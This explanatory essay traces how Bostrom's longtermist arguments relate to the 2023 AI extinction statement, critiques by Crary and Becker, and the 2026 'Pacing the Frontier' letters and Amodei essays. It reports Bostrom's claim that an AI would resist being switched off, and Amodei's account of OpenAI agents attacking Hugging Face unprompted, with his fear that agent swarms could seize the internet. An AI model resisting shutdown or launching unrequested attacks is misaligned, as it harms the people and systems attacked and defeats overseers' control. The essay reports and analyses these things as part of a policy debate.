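Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI risk to a far larger audience, and some of the book comes directly from his earlier papers. He again estimated how many simulated lives the reachable universe could support, and got at least 10^58, a million times his 2013 estimate. He also kept his 2003 distinction between concern for all future lives, which favors safety, and concern for present people, which gives some reason for haste.

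Most of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about whether the danger from AI is real, which the earlier papers hardly discussed. Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal and that, whatever its goal, it would usually have reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. Neither claim depends on how many people will live in the future, so a reader who ignored the book's estimate of 10^58 possible future lives would still have grounds for alarm. Elon Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He co-founded OpenAI the following year.

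In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement signed by AI scientists and company leaders. The statement, quoted in the group's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

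The wording resembles the title of Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, but the claim is different in three ways:

- Bostrom wrote about all existential risks, including permanent stagnation and tyranny. The statement is about extinction, and only from AI.
- He argued that on many moral theories, the risk should dominate every other concern. The signers made it one priority among several.
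- His case depended largely on future generations. The signers gave no reason at all, and killing everyone alive is reason enough.

These arguments probably had some influence on the statement. Bostrom, Ord, MacAskill and Yudkowsky all signed it, according to a summary of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) by Manuel Del Río Rodríguez, a contributor to the EA Forum. Open Philanthropy had also funded the center. But "global priority" is a common phrase in policy documents, and Peter Singer signed too, although Crary describes him as sceptical of the idea that humanity is at a uniquely important moment. The organizers deliberately kept the text short. In a preamble reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that it can be hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to open up discussion. Because they wrote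 the statement for that purpose, it is poor evidence of why any one person signed it.

### Do these priorities neglect present harms?

Crary objects that longtermism "diverts attention from current misery". If we set priorities by the number of possible future people, a disaster that kills hundreds of millions but leaves humanity able to recover counts for little. Her main example is climate change, which is already killing people and driving them from their homes. She finds it disturbing that Ord and MacAskill ask whether warming would cause extinction or "only" kill billions. She also fears that stakes this large could justify almost any means, a danger that Bostrom had acknowledged in 2013.

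Her deeper objection is to the method. She argues that to understand an injustice, people have to know its history and the social arrangements that keep it going. In her view, someone who adds up well-being from a detached point of view, across all places and times, can't see these things. So she also rejects Singer's proposal to return to fighting poverty, which he thinks is about as likely as anything else to improve the long-term future. She thinks longtermism appeals to billionaires because it leaves unexamined the economic system that made them rich.

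Crary also criticizes the argument in Beckstead's thesis that saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more for humanity's future than saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are more innovative and productive. She sees this as part of a "racist strain" in longtermist thinking. The argument follows from counting ripple effects while holding everything else equal. In practice, a donor can save many more lives with the same money in a poor country. But the example shows how concern for the far future can change the value placed on lives today.

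Becker, a science writer trained in cosmology, reaches similar conclusions from different arguments. He argues that longtermist calculations are unstable because a tiny change in a probability can reverse the policy they recommend. He thinks nuclear war and climate change are political problems that new technology won't solve. He also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who objects that surveys of AI risk use unrepresentative samples and leave artificial general intelligence undefined.

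Defenders have replied to several of these points. Del Río Rodríguez complains that *More Everything Forever* says little about effective altruists' spending on malaria nets and cash for poor families, or about the large shares of their incomes that Ord and MacAskill give away. Another reader sympathizes with many of Becker's criticisms and disputes Del Río Rodríguez's claim that an existential risk is much worse than any disaster that doesn't lead to extinction. This reader argues that survivors of a great disaster would have to rebuild with less fossil fuel and then go through a dangerous period again. If that makes the disaster a tenth as bad as extinction, it deserves as much attention as an extinction risk one tenth as likely. The reader thinks it at least defensible that extreme climate change is ten times as likely as an AI that kills everyone.

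Ord's own ranking reflects a different view of the probabilities. He puts the existential risk from climate change over the next century at about 0.1 percent, a hundredth of his figure for AI. Becker accuses him and MacAskill of ignoring mainstream climate science. Del Río Rodríguez checked the notes and found a philosopher's book review and an article based on a few selected researchers, but no survey of the field. Another commenter pointed out that nobody seems to have asked climate scientists for their probability of catastrophe, as AI researchers have been asked in surveys, so the two groups' opinions are hard to compare.

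Crary and Becker are right that the total view, with a large enough future, can outweigh almost any present harm. That criticism has much less force against someone who thinks AI could kill people within a few decades, because the victims would include people alive today. Whether the movement diverted money from the poor depends on what donors would otherwise have done. Crary reports that groups linked to effective altruism came to direct over $400 million a year, but we can't tell from that total how much would otherwise have gone to global health. The roughly $36 million in Future Fund commitments she lists went to the movement's own institutions and associated projects, which supports her complaint about self-enrichment more directly than the one about neglected suffering.

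### The 2026 appeals

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow the automation of AI research if that becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The letter had 1,224 signatures by the time the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

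The employees' main reason was the risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They added that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. The letter contains nothing about extinction, future generations or the number of lives at stake. The nearest thing to these is its opening remark that AI could help create a dramatically better future.

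Some of the signers gave their own reasons:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".
- Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, feared that every nation would lose an international race. He wanted the option of a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought a change of pace might be needed and would take preparation.
- Vie McCoy of OpenAI hoped for a galaxy shared with many superintelligences, and also for an end to death and disease.

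McCoy's mention of the galaxy recalls Bostrom's argument about settling the supercluster, but the others wrote about survival and control. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter played down the danger, and his complaint was also about probability. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or over 90 percent, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about its safety in that way.

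The employees' omissions are weak evidence of their private motives. Mowshowitz thinks the authors described the existential threats vaguely so that people with different views could sign, and Fortune (2026) also found the language notably careful. Even someone who had joined an AI company because of Bostrom's arguments would have had no reason to insist on mentioning them.

The list of names offers a little more evidence. A copy saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Joe Carlsmith, who signed as an Anthropic employee, had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, and Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, had been a researcher at Bostrom's institute. Andrew Trask used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3 percent of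 OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's. Anthropic has had the closest ties to effective altruism of the three, so its higher rate fits the idea that the movement shaped its staff's concerns, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed.

That chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worked out the mathematics of Karnofsky's adjustment for rough estimates in 2011. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors. That acceleration also weakens the doubt raised in 2013 that human-level AI might be too distant to influence. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked.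 He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with the potential damage growing after that.

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he named cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as dangers that depend on how carefully companies build AI. He opposed stopping or pausing development, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

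Amodei's reasoning is much closer to the second half of Bostrom's 2003 paper than to the first. Amodei weighs lives that AI might save soon against lives it might endanger soon, much as the models of AI timing for existing people do. These stated reasons don't require valuing people who may never exist. Shulman and Thornley had already argued that governments could justify spending heavily on such risks for the sake of living citizens.

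Concern for present people and concern for future generations also lead to the same advice when the delay is short. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. At current death rates, a two-year delay is worthwhile for present people if it removes roughly 1.5 percentage points of risk. On the total view, a much smaller reduction is enough, so someone could support his plan for either reason. The two concerns would lead to different advice about the indefinite ban that Carroll mentioned, because everyone now alive might die before it ended. Someone who cares mainly about future generations could accept that for a safer future, but someone who counts only present people could accept it only if the danger were extreme or the benefits of AI modest.
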